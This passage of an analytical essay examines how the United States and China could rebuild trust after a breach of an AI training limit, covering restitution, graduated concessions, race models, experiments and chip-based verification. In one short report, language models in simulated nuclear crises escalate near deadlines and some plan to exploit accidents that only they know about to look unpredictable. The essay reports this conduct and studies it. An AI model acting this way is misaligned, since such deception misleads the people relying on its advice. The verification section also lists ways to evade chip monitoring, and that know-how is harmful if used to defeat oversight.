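After cheating, the United States might refuse the penalty and defect again. It would get 1 in this round instead of 0, but it would still owe a round of restraint, so it would get 0 in the next round instead of 3. Accepting the penalty at once is at least as good if 3*d* ≥ 1, or *d* is at least one third. Any state patient enough to be deterred by the penalty would therefore also accept it after cheating.

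China gets 5 in the penalty round and would get only 3 by canceling it, so the United States can't persuade it to cancel. The penalty also wastes less than mutual defection, since the two states together get 5 in that round, compared with 2 if both defect and 6 if both show restraint. It also hurts the offender more. At a discount factor of 0.9, one penalty round lowers the United States' payoff by 2.7, which is more than the 2 it gained by cheating, while one round of mutual defection would lower it by only 1.8.

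A single penalty round doesn't fully compensate China. China loses 3 in the breach and gains back 2 in the next round, worth 1.8 at the time of the breach, so it is still 1.2 worse off than if the United States had complied. With two penalty rounds, it is 0.4 better off. Two rounds also deter less patient states, down to a discount factor of 0.46, but those with a discount factor below 0.58 would refuse to serve the penalty.

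Because China profits from the penalty, it has a motive to falsely allege breaches. A scheme like this therefore needs a method for verifying alleged breaches, and both sides must accept that method before any penalty begins.

It also depends on the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In the assurance game, China would lose by imposing the penalty and would rather cancel it. But deterrence matters less there. After a breach, China would want a reason to believe that the United States is still a normal type, and the United States might provide one by accepting a penalty.

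### Restitution between states

Restitution has a narrower meaning in law than a round of one-sided restraint. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that has committed a wrongful act must restore the situation that existed before it, unless this is impossible or the burden would be far out of proportion to the benefit. The state must also compensate for any damage that restoration doesn't repair. It may also owe what the articles call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgment of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, but this must not take a form that humiliates the state.

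The Soviet agreement to eliminate the Krasnoyarsk radar was restitution in this sense. Training an AI model is much harder to undo than building a radar, which is a single visible structure. If the American laboratory deleted the model it had trained over the limit, its researchers would keep what they had learned, and China would have to trust that no copies survived.

The United States could instead compensate China. Letting China carry out one training run of the same size while American laboratories kept to the limit would match the payoff table most closely. But if the two governments had set the limit because they considered larger systems dangerous, this would leave the world with two dangerous systems instead of one. It would make more sense for American laboratories to train well below the limit for a fixed period while China trained up to it, so that China would catch up without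 anyone having to break the limit again.

Washington could also offer something outside the agreement, such as licenses for better chips. Both governments can count chips, and they already bargain over them. The offer would be awkward for an administration that had described its chip controls as a matter of national security, not something to trade. A late incident report is much simpler to remedy, because the government that filed it could hand over the full record and pay for any damage the delay had caused.

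The United States and China have some experience of restitution. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. President Clinton apologized, and his government said it had identified the wrong building from outdated maps. Beijing did not accept this explanation and suspended military contacts and arms control talks. By the end of the year, Washington had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage protesters had done to American diplomatic property.

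The payments settled the claims even though the two governments never agreed on whether the bombing was an accident. That is encouraging for AI incidents, where intent may be just as hard to prove. But nobody could deny that American bombs had fallen, and Washington lost no strategic advantage by paying. If Washington carried out a secret training run, it could deny having done so, and full restitution would mean giving up the lead it had gained by cheating.

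Leaders have other reasons to resist admitting a defection and making restitution. Domestic opponents can use an admission against them, and the rival can use it as grounds to ask for more. It may also alarm allies who had supported the government's denials. The two sides are likely to disagree about how much restitution is owed, since people tend to see the harm they cause as smaller than the harm they suffer. A president near the end of his term would bear the embarrassment, while most of the benefit from restored cooperation would go to his successor.

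A leader may also doubt that the rival will return to restraint after collecting the penalty. Suppose the United States thinks there is some chance that China will return to restraint after one penalty round, and that otherwise both will defect from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting the penalty is better than permanent mutual defection if that chance is above about 6 percent. With a discount factor of 0.5, the chance must be above 50 percent. By this calculation, a patient government should accept the penalty even when it trusts its rival very little. But the calculation leaves out any lasting damage from holding back for a round, which will be the main concern of a government that expects the AI race to end soon.

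Restitution is hardest for a government that has already accused its rival of bad faith. To make restitution, it would have to admit that its breach gave the rival a good reason to withdraw, and so take back an accusation it had made to its voters and allies.

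## Costly first steps after trust has failed

Restitution requires a government to admit a breach, or at least to accept a penalty for one. If neither Washington nor Beijing will do that, one of them can still try reassurance, by giving up something valuable to show that it prefers mutual restraint. The two governments don't have to agree on who broke the training limit first. But the concession has to be one that a hostile government wouldn't make and that a well-meaning government could survive if the other side took advantage of it.

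### How large a first step must be

Kydd models reassurance as a two-round game. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a version in which a normal state has the same assurance-game payoffs as before, apart from scale. It gets 1 for mutual restraint and 0.5 for defecting alone, while a hostile state gets the reverse. Both states move at the same time, see what the other did, and move again. The first round matters *s* times as much as the second, so *s* measures the size of the first step.

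Unlike Acemoglu and Wolitzky's bad type, Kydd's hostile state can show restraint in the first round in order to exploit the other side in the second.

Promises can't be used to tell the two kinds of state apart either, because a hostile state risks nothing by making one and may gain a trusting victim.

Suppose each side believes that the other is normal with probability *t*, which is 1 minus its mistrust, and that each will treat restraint in the first round as proof of good intentions. A hostile state that defects at once expects *t* × *s*, since it gains only if the other side is normal. If it pretends instead, it expects *t*(0.5*s* + 1) − (1 − *t*)0.5*s*, because it might exploit a normal state in round 2 but might also meet another hostile state in round 1. Pretending doesn't pay if

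*s* ≥ 2*t*.

A normal state that shows restraint expects *t*(*s* + 1) − (1 − *t*)0.5*s*. If it defects first, it expects only 0.5*st*, because the other side will then take it for hostile. If *t* is below one half, restraint is worth the risk as long as

*s* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

Take mistrust of two thirds, so that *t* is one third. In a single round a normal state would defect, since the break-even level of mistrust is 0.5. In the two-round game, the first step works if its stakes are between 0.67 and 2 times those of the second:

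| Stakes of the first round | Normal state: restraint or defection | Hostile state: restraint or defection | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 or 0.07 | 0.27 or 0.13 | The hostile state pretends |
| 1 | 0.33 or 0.17 | 0.17 or 0.33 | Only the normal state shows restraint |
| 3 | 0.33 or 0.50 | −0.17 or 1.00 | Neither shows restraint |

Lower trust requires a smaller first step. In the earlier Bayes example, one apparent breach raised China's mistrust to 0.83. If the United States mistrusts China just as much, the first step has to be between a third and a half as important as what follows. With mistrust of 0.9, the range falls to between a fifth and a quarter. A small step can be informative when trust is low because a hostile state also expects its opponent to be hostile, so it expects less later benefit from pretending to be trustworthy.

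Kydd concludes that two normal states can always find a suitable step, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes). This holds in the model, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low, and no foreign ministry could measure whether a concession was worth a fifth or a quarter of a future training limit. The result also requires each side to expect the other to respond to a concession. If both expect it to be ignored, defecting in both rounds is also an equilibrium, though Kydd sets this case aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to cooperate.

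Starting small is therefore sensible, but small steps become less informative as trust recovers. When *t* rises from one sixth to one half, the smallest step that a hostile state won't copy grows from a third of the later stakes to all of them. If the United States and China began by exchanging incident reports and did nothing more for years, their growing confidence might rest on behavior that a hostile government would also have kept up. The two countries would need something closer to the relationships that the economist Joel Watson studied in 1999, in which the stakes start low and then rise.

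### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of this idea in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. The strategy is known as GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces each step in advance, carries it out on schedule whether or not its rival has responded, and invites the rival to reply with a step of its own choosing. The steps should be easy to check and small enough that the state can still defend itself. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates in proportion and then resumes its efforts to reduce tension. As the rival reciprocates, the steps get larger.

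When two states keep retaliating against each other, Osgood's strategy gives one of them a reason to stop first and to keep showing restraint for a while even if the other does not reciprocate. Announcing each step also makes the rival less likely to overlook or misread it.

Osgood wanted each step to be small enough to leave a state's security intact, but a hostile state could safely take the same steps, so the first few should not persuade anyone who is seriously worried. A series of them can add up to real evidence that a state is not hostile, and the state taking them can stop early if its rival only exploits them.

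In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), the psychologists Lindskold and Collins tested Osgood's strategy in the laboratory. They had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed strategies. One followed Osgood: it stated its general intent, announced each choice beforehand and responded with some retaliation when the subject exploited it. Another used its announcements to deceive, and a third played tit-for-tat. Including groups made the study more relevant to governments, which decide in groups. Lindskold also reviewed the wider experimental literature that year and found that it broadly supported Osgood, since people cooperated more with an opponent who announced cooperative moves and then made them.

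Retaliation seems to have been part of why this worked. In a related experiment, subjects could penalize an opponent, who later promised to cooperate. At first, subjects cooperated more with an opponent who had answered their penalties with equal ones. The effect faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when subjects exploited its promises.

These experiments support Osgood's claim that announced concessions can change behavior. They are weaker evidence about trust between states, because the subjects risked no military losses and had no history with their opponent.

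### Kennedy's test moratorium

After an earlier understanding had failed, President John F. Kennedy took a step much like the ones Osgood had in mind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. Moscow resumed in September 1961, and many American officials felt deceived because the Soviets must have prepared the tests while their diplomats were still negotiating a ban.

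On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced new talks in Moscow and asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union. The Soviet press printed the speech, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev praised it. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which avoided the long dispute over inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

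The response was quick, but the moratorium was a poor signal by Kydd's standard, because a hostile American government might well have made the same offer. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, could still test underground, and could resume atmospheric testing if another country did.

Several other things could explain the Soviet response, and any of them might have produced a treaty without the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Their governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, so most of the arguments were familiar. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China, and talks between the two communist parties broke down in Moscow that July.

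Kennedy's announcement may have worked more by showing Khrushchev that the moment was right than by proving anything about American motives. Two normal states that already trust each other enough to cooperate can each be waiting for the other to begin, and then even a public step that sacrifices little can help. The Soviet reaction doesn't show that either government had stopped seeing the other as hostile. Both kept building missiles and testing underground.

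### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev took similar first steps after becoming Soviet leader in March 1985, but they got a very different reception. In April he froze the deployment of SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe. In August he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, until February 1987. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda, said the Soviets had just completed the tests they needed, and kept testing.

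Gorbachev kept up a unilateral step for eighteen months, as Osgood recommended, but the Americans didn't join him. The Soviets had answered Kennedy's narrower and more conditional offer within weeks. The difference probably came from what the other government already wanted, since the size of the step can't explain it.

Later concessions were harder to dismiss. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country sent inspectors to check the other. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by February 1989. Later that year Moscow allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall.

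American opinion changed over several years. In his 2005 book, Kydd treats the 1987 treaty as the first important costly signal. In May 1988, President Reagan said in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time. But even after Gorbachev had announced the troop cuts, the first Bush administration spent the early months of 1989 reviewing whether he could be trusted.

Reforms inside the Soviet Union may have begun to restore trust before the missile treaty did. Gorbachev allowed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov to return from internal exile in December 1986, let many more Soviet Jews emigrate and loosened censorship. Secretary of State George Shultz later recalled that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest skeptics. A government can take a large step of this kind with little fear that its rival will exploit it. Washington could have gained from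 a one-sided cut in Soviet missiles, but it couldn't use Sakharov's freedom to attack the Soviet Union. Kydd's upper limit on the size of a first step comes from the fear of exploitation, so it matters much less here. However, reform at home is evidence about foreign policy only if the two usually go together.

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union conceded because it could no longer afford the competition. Some proponents credit Reagan's military spending, while others stress that the Soviet economy was failing anyway. Other scholars give more weight to new ideas among Gorbachev's advisers. In 1994 Richard Bitzinger asked Osgood's admirers whether arms control had succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them.

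If weakness forced Gorbachev's concessions, they revealed less about Soviet intentions. But withdrawing tanks from near a border makes a surprise attack harder, whatever the motive. Some of the concessions reassured the West by removing a capability as well as by providing evidence, and historians can't easily separate the two effects. It is harder to remove a capability with a limit on AI training, because a government that closes a laboratory keeps its researchers and can usually rent or build another.

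### Kydd's game in the laboratory

A historical concession has many possible causes, but in a laboratory, experimenters can vary the size of the first step and hold everything else constant. Yoder and Haynes did this with 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions that produced 8,046 observations.

The computer paired subjects at random and assigned each a normal or hostile type. Subjects knew their own type and the probability that their partner was normal, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a normal subject earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. For hostile subjects, the first two amounts were swapped. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. Between rounds, subjects guessed their partner's type and said how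 confident they were, earning $0.50 if the guess was right.

Signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. As the first-round stakes rose, both types cooperated less, but hostile subjects stopped sooner. Normal subjects' share of cooperative first moves therefore rose from under 60 percent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 percent at the highest. Subjects noticed this, and a cooperative move increased their trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of normal subjects were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

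But the subjects cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, every pair of normal subjects should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, cooperation was highest at stakes of 0.6, where it was just over 40 percent. Even when the chance of a normal partner was two thirds, cooperation never exceeded 54 percent.

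Prior trust also mattered more than Kydd's conclusion suggests. When the chance of a normal partner was one third, between 60 and 80 percent of normal pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with stakes between 0.4 and 1. Yoder and Haynes point out that this doesn't refute the model's logic, because the range of suitable steps shrinks when trust is low. But it is evidence against the hope that two very suspicious governments need only find the right gesture to start cooperating.

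Many subjects lost money through caution. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, a normal subject who cooperated first could expect $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Yet across the conditions where cooperating was the better choice, normal subjects defected 43 percent of the time. Experience didn't change how people played. After seeing a partner cooperate, normal subjects who had defected guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated.

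Yoder and Haynes suggest that policymakers may reason better than students, in which case governments would reassure each other more often than these subjects did. But the subjects knew the exact payoffs and the exact probability of a normal partner, and they always saw the other's move correctly, which governments can't always do. This difference in information probably matters more than any difference in reasoning, though nobody has tested that experimentally.

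### Reassurance when one side may win outright

In Kydd's game the stakes of the second round are limited, but an AI race might end with a far bigger prize. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against every rival and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is even likely to be possible, but fear of it might lead a rival to start a war to prevent it. They ask how Washington could show that it would not use the advantage to threaten another country's survival. This promise is narrower than a training limit, because the United States would still build the system.

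In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only Washington knows which. The United States sends a signal, and China then decides whether to attack. If China does not attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate China. Suppose war has a payoff of -10 for each side, domination is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and 0 to a restrained one, and being dominated has a payoff of -100 for China.

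A sunk cost is one that the United States pays whatever it does later. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it also expects to gain 50 afterwards. An aggressive government would therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, so China learns nothing from the payment. Costs paid in later installments fail for the same reason. Kydd's method works only if well-meaning states are more willing than hostile ones to take risks for cooperation, but here the aggressive state has more to gain from calming its rival.

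A penalty of 50 or more, imposed only if the United States uses its advantage, would deter even an aggressive government. Both types of government would accept the penalty, so China would still not learn which one it faced, but it would have less need to know. A deposit that Washington gets back only if it does not use its advantage has the same effect. A penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the country gained by it, and other governments might have no way to punish a state that dominated them.

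Intentions can also change. In this example, China should hold off only if it sees at most a 10 percent chance that a restrained United States will become aggressive, since 10 percent of a loss of 100 equals the expected loss from war. A new president or the experience of holding so much power could raise that chance.

Patell and Guest discuss a range of measures, and a hostile government could fake or reverse some of them much more easily than others:

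| Measure | How a hostile government could get around it |
|---|---|
| Private assurances | Give them insincerely, at no cost |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Replace them |
| Telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Retrain the models cheaply |
| A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Use a weapon or a kind of attack that the law doesn't cover |
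| Keeping AI chips in a country outside American control and using them remotely | Seize the chips during the attack |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Build others in secret without the lock |

The first three kinds of measure are the easiest to fake or undo. Legislation takes longer to reverse, and breaking it openly would at least cause a fight in Washington. The chips abroad look most like the deposit in the model, because the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked. But if AI made the United States much richer, the threat of losing chips that seem valuable today might not deter it. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to the last kind of measure now. Some steps could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead Beijing to think such weapons were close.

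Measures that make Washington's good intentions somewhat more believable, without proving them, may be enough if China is unsure about the threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then use it. The combined risk is 15 percent, above the 10 percent that would justify war. Lowering only the last figure to 40 percent brings the combined risk down to 10 percent.

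This case is more realistic, but it depends on estimates that nobody can check, and it offers Beijing little reassurance if Beijing becomes more confident that the advantage is real. The signals would then have to be stronger, just when an aggressive government had more reason to fake them. Checking that a concession is real is also a problem, especially for secret models and weapons.

### Concessions to a state that has cheated

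Many officials would object that a gesture toward a government that has just cheated rewards the cheating. Patell and Guest address a related objection, that the United States should not make concessions to adversaries. They reply that the aim is to benefit the United States by making war less likely. This reply is less convincing for a country that has just been cheated, because its response also affects whether the other side will cheat again.

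The objection holds when the rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the gesture cancels a penalty the rival expected. In the earlier example, the losses from two rounds of mutual defection outweighed the gain from cheating, but the losses from one round did not. If China makes peace after only one round, the United States still gains overall from cheating. The United States would gain even more if China alone showed restraint in the second round, and it would learn that cheating brings concessions.

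It also holds when the concession gives the cheater something the other side can't take back. If China let the United States keep training above the limit as a goodwill gesture, American laboratories could use the resulting models in later research even if the gesture failed.

The objection is much weaker if the rival has assurance-game payoffs. Such a rival probably broke the limit out of fear or by mistake, and easing its fear makes another breach less likely. But a breach is also evidence that the rival is hostile, so China should take the objection more seriously after a breach than before it.

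Who takes the first step matters too. If the United States cheated, the main doubt is about American intentions, and a Chinese concession can't settle it. A concession can only show Washington that China is willing to cooperate and test whether Washington reciprocates. A costly first step by the United States would address the doubt directly, without rewarding the side that cheated. But Washington may refuse to move first after accusing China of bad faith, and China would then have to choose between offering a small concession as a test and offering nothing.

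China can run such a test without canceling the penalty. It could keep the training ceiling suspended for the two rounds it announced, as Osgood's rule of measured retaliation would allow, while sending Washington fuller incident reports than the agreement requires. The reports would give American laboratories little advantage. But a hostile China would lose only slightly more by sending them, so Washington would have reason to wait for a larger step before changing its mind.

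## Hidden progress, verification and the fear of losing the race

Threats to retaliate, promises to forgive and offers of restitution all take effect in a later round. They matter little to China if it expects the United States to win the AI race before then. They also work only if each government can see what the other is doing, but a laboratory can hide its best system until it chooses to release it.

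### When the race has an end

If both governments know which round will be the last, and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, each will defect in that round because the other can't punish it afterward. In the round before, each expects the other to defect next time whatever happens now, so the threat of future defection deters neither, and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory the agreement collapses as soon as the two sides sign it.

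Nobody knows when the AI race will end, or whether it will. That uncertainty helps deter cheating, because there is always some chance of another round in which to punish a cheater. If *h* is the chance that the current round is the last and *d* is the discount factor, a payoff in the next round is worth *d* × (1 − *h*) as much as the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, tit-for-tat stops deterring defection once *h* passes 26 percent, and even permanent retaliation stops deterring it once *h* passes 44 percent.

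Those figures rest on the assumption that cheating has no effect on who wins. Deterrence is weaker still if a government thinks, even mistakenly, that one secret training run could decide the race.

Two states in an assurance game are less exposed to this problem if they trust each other. But as the end approaches, a normal government should be less reassured by its rival's record of keeping to the limit, because a hostile rival may have done so only to avoid retaliation.

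Reassurance also becomes harder, because in Kydd's game the first concession must be larger when more is at stake afterward. If control of a decisive technology is at stake, no concession on chips or inspections is anywhere near large enough.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

A race can also be dangerous without a finish line. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking firms that develop AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They say only that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition".

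At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Even if that firm pauses, its existing system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

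A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, *β*, with its rival's, so both firms profit if they advance equally. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, which carries no risk.

In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever the leader is above the threshold. What the firms do depends on how this rate compares with the growth they would give up by slowing down. If both pace instead of racing, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps growing at its expense. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, those two amounts are 0.5 and 1:

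| Disaster rate above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Both firms earn more by racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either | Each firm's best reply is to do what the other does |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | A firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that races |

The middle range works much like an assurance game. At a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 for each unit of a firm's starting profit, while racing is worth only 0.34. Both firms would rather they both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

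Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favor pacing. They also note that the firms in their model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and that counting that harm would make pacing easier to support. Governments should count at least the harm to their own citizens, so a state may have reason to pace even when a firm would race.

If the two firms start at different capability levels, the pacing rule has the follower develop at full speed while the leader holds back, pausing if it is above the threshold and moving along it otherwise. Once they are level, both pace. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is on the threshold at 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. With *g* at one half, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time, when both are at 0.30. The follower's faster development adds no danger, since danger depends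 only on the leader's capability.

The leader waits because it expects the follower to stop sprinting once they are level. If the follower would keep racing anyway, the leader gets 0.3396 from waiting and then racing, and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it doesn't wait. It also won't wait if safety is too far behind, because the pause would last too long and the danger would continue throughout.

A treaty on this pattern would require the United States to give up its lead, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's insistence on staying ahead. It would also have to state explicitly that China may sprint until it catches up. Otherwise Washington could mistake the sprint for a defection, leading to the kind of dispute that waiting for China was meant to prevent.

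### How long cheating can stay hidden

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's new system only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead equal to the lag times (1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it never closes the gap.

Their formula shows how long a lag pacing can survive. Keep the same numbers as before, write *λ* for the constant disaster rate and *L* for the lag, and let *a* = 1.5 + *λ* and *b* = 2 + *λ*. Secret racing is then worth

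(1 − e^(−*aL*)) / *a* + e^(−*aL*) / *b*.

The first term covers the time before the rival finds out and the second the open race that follows. Pacing is worth 0.40, so a firm will cheat if the formula gives more than that:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The unit of time is arbitrary, but the relative lengths of the lags are still informative. Raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long. If the rate is below 0.5, the firms would rather race, so pacing fails even with perfect transparency. Pacing holds under any degree of secrecy once the rate reaches 1, because racing is then not worth the danger.

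Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. Between states, that evaluator would be a foreign inspector, and either government would find it much harder to admit one. Shortening the lag also doesn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The model leaves out some of the worst problems between Washington and Beijing because it assumes both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. If Beijing put the disaster rate at 0.4 and Washington put it at 0.9, Beijing would want to race however good the monitoring was. The model also assumes that nobody misreads anything and that the rival does learn the truth, though late.

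### How people behave in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival's progress. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

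Players also got a small number of points each round. If both were safe, they got 1 point each, and if both were unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model is shared.

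The race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who are always safe can each expect half the prize plus 9 points, or 59. Two who are always unsafe can expect half the prize plus 18, or 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent. The other combinations show which game each group was playing:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
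|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, both players do better if both are unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is an assurance game if each player must make the same choice in every round. It is a prisoner's dilemma between about 13 and 51 percent, a range the experiment didn't test.

Players could also change their choices during the race, which made a small early cheat very tempting. One unsafe round is enough to lead by half a step for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that round carries a setback risk of less than 7 percent and is worth about 103 points if the rival stays safe throughout, so only the rival's response can deter a player from cheating.

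The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected participants to choose safely more often when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups made unsafe choices about 56 percent of the time. Attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play. Participants in the 10 percent group, which they added later, made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time.

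Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind made people act less safely, is weaker. This pattern appeared after rounds in which both players had been safe, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates were reversed, and players who were ahead made more unsafe choices. The researchers also caution that these associations don't establish causation.

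The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. If falling behind does have that effect, a leader would have another reason to let its rival catch up. But the participants were playing for £2, so we can't infer much from their choices about how a government would behave when it fears for its security.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises, some with deadlines, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing national leaders. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, usually after showing restraint, but won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. This fits how a competitor might act when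 a race is about to end. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be separated from that of other differences between the scenarios.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Some models then planned to profit from looking unpredictable. These results come from three models in a game and would bear on governments mainly if leaders relied on such models for advice.

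### What inspectors could check

Better verification could shorten the time that cheating stays hidden. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make one of the more detailed proposals, which is to attach a small second processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove to another government what the chip had been doing, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed ceiling.

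The processor can report only on the chip it guards, so the two governments would also have to keep track of chips and data centers:

| What to check | How to check it | How a cheater might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Put cameras and foreign staff in factories and test random samples | Make chips secretly without the extra processor |
| Data centers | Keep a register of factories, chips and sites | Move chips to a secret site and claim they were lost |
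| Training runs | Have the chips issue signed records | Tamper with the processor or use older chips that lack it |

Random testing is more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but less than a 10 percent chance of catching any if only 100 are altered. Examining one in 200 would raise the chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 to over 99 percent.

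Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a forbidden run is fairly hard to hide, but modifying or running an existing model takes far fewer. A thief might need to break into only one protected device to copy a powerful model out of the system. Better algorithms may eventually make training runs below the ceiling dangerous too. Aarne and Petrie also note that whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result, which a chip can't observe. For the same reason, a chip record probably couldn't show whether an officer had considered a weapon's recommendation or had just pressed a button.

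Both governments would have to trust the extra processor. Each has reason to fear a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The two countries could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Either would take time to develop, which is a drawback if the governments start only after trust has failed.

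### What an inspection gives away

A human inspector who visits a laboratory might learn how it trains its models, where it keeps its computers and how well it protects them. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, so they would be unlikely to welcome such visits. Checking chips electronically is attractive because, if it worked, it would prove what the parties had agreed to verify and reveal little else. The chips' operator would know exactly what it was proving and could refuse an improper request.

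But the electronic check depends on human inspection elsewhere, including foreign staff in chip factories and background checks on factory workers. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that American inspectors would learn which imported parts Chinese factories can't run without, and that Washington would then restrict those parts. Beijing could use similar knowledge about American factories to target its mineral controls.

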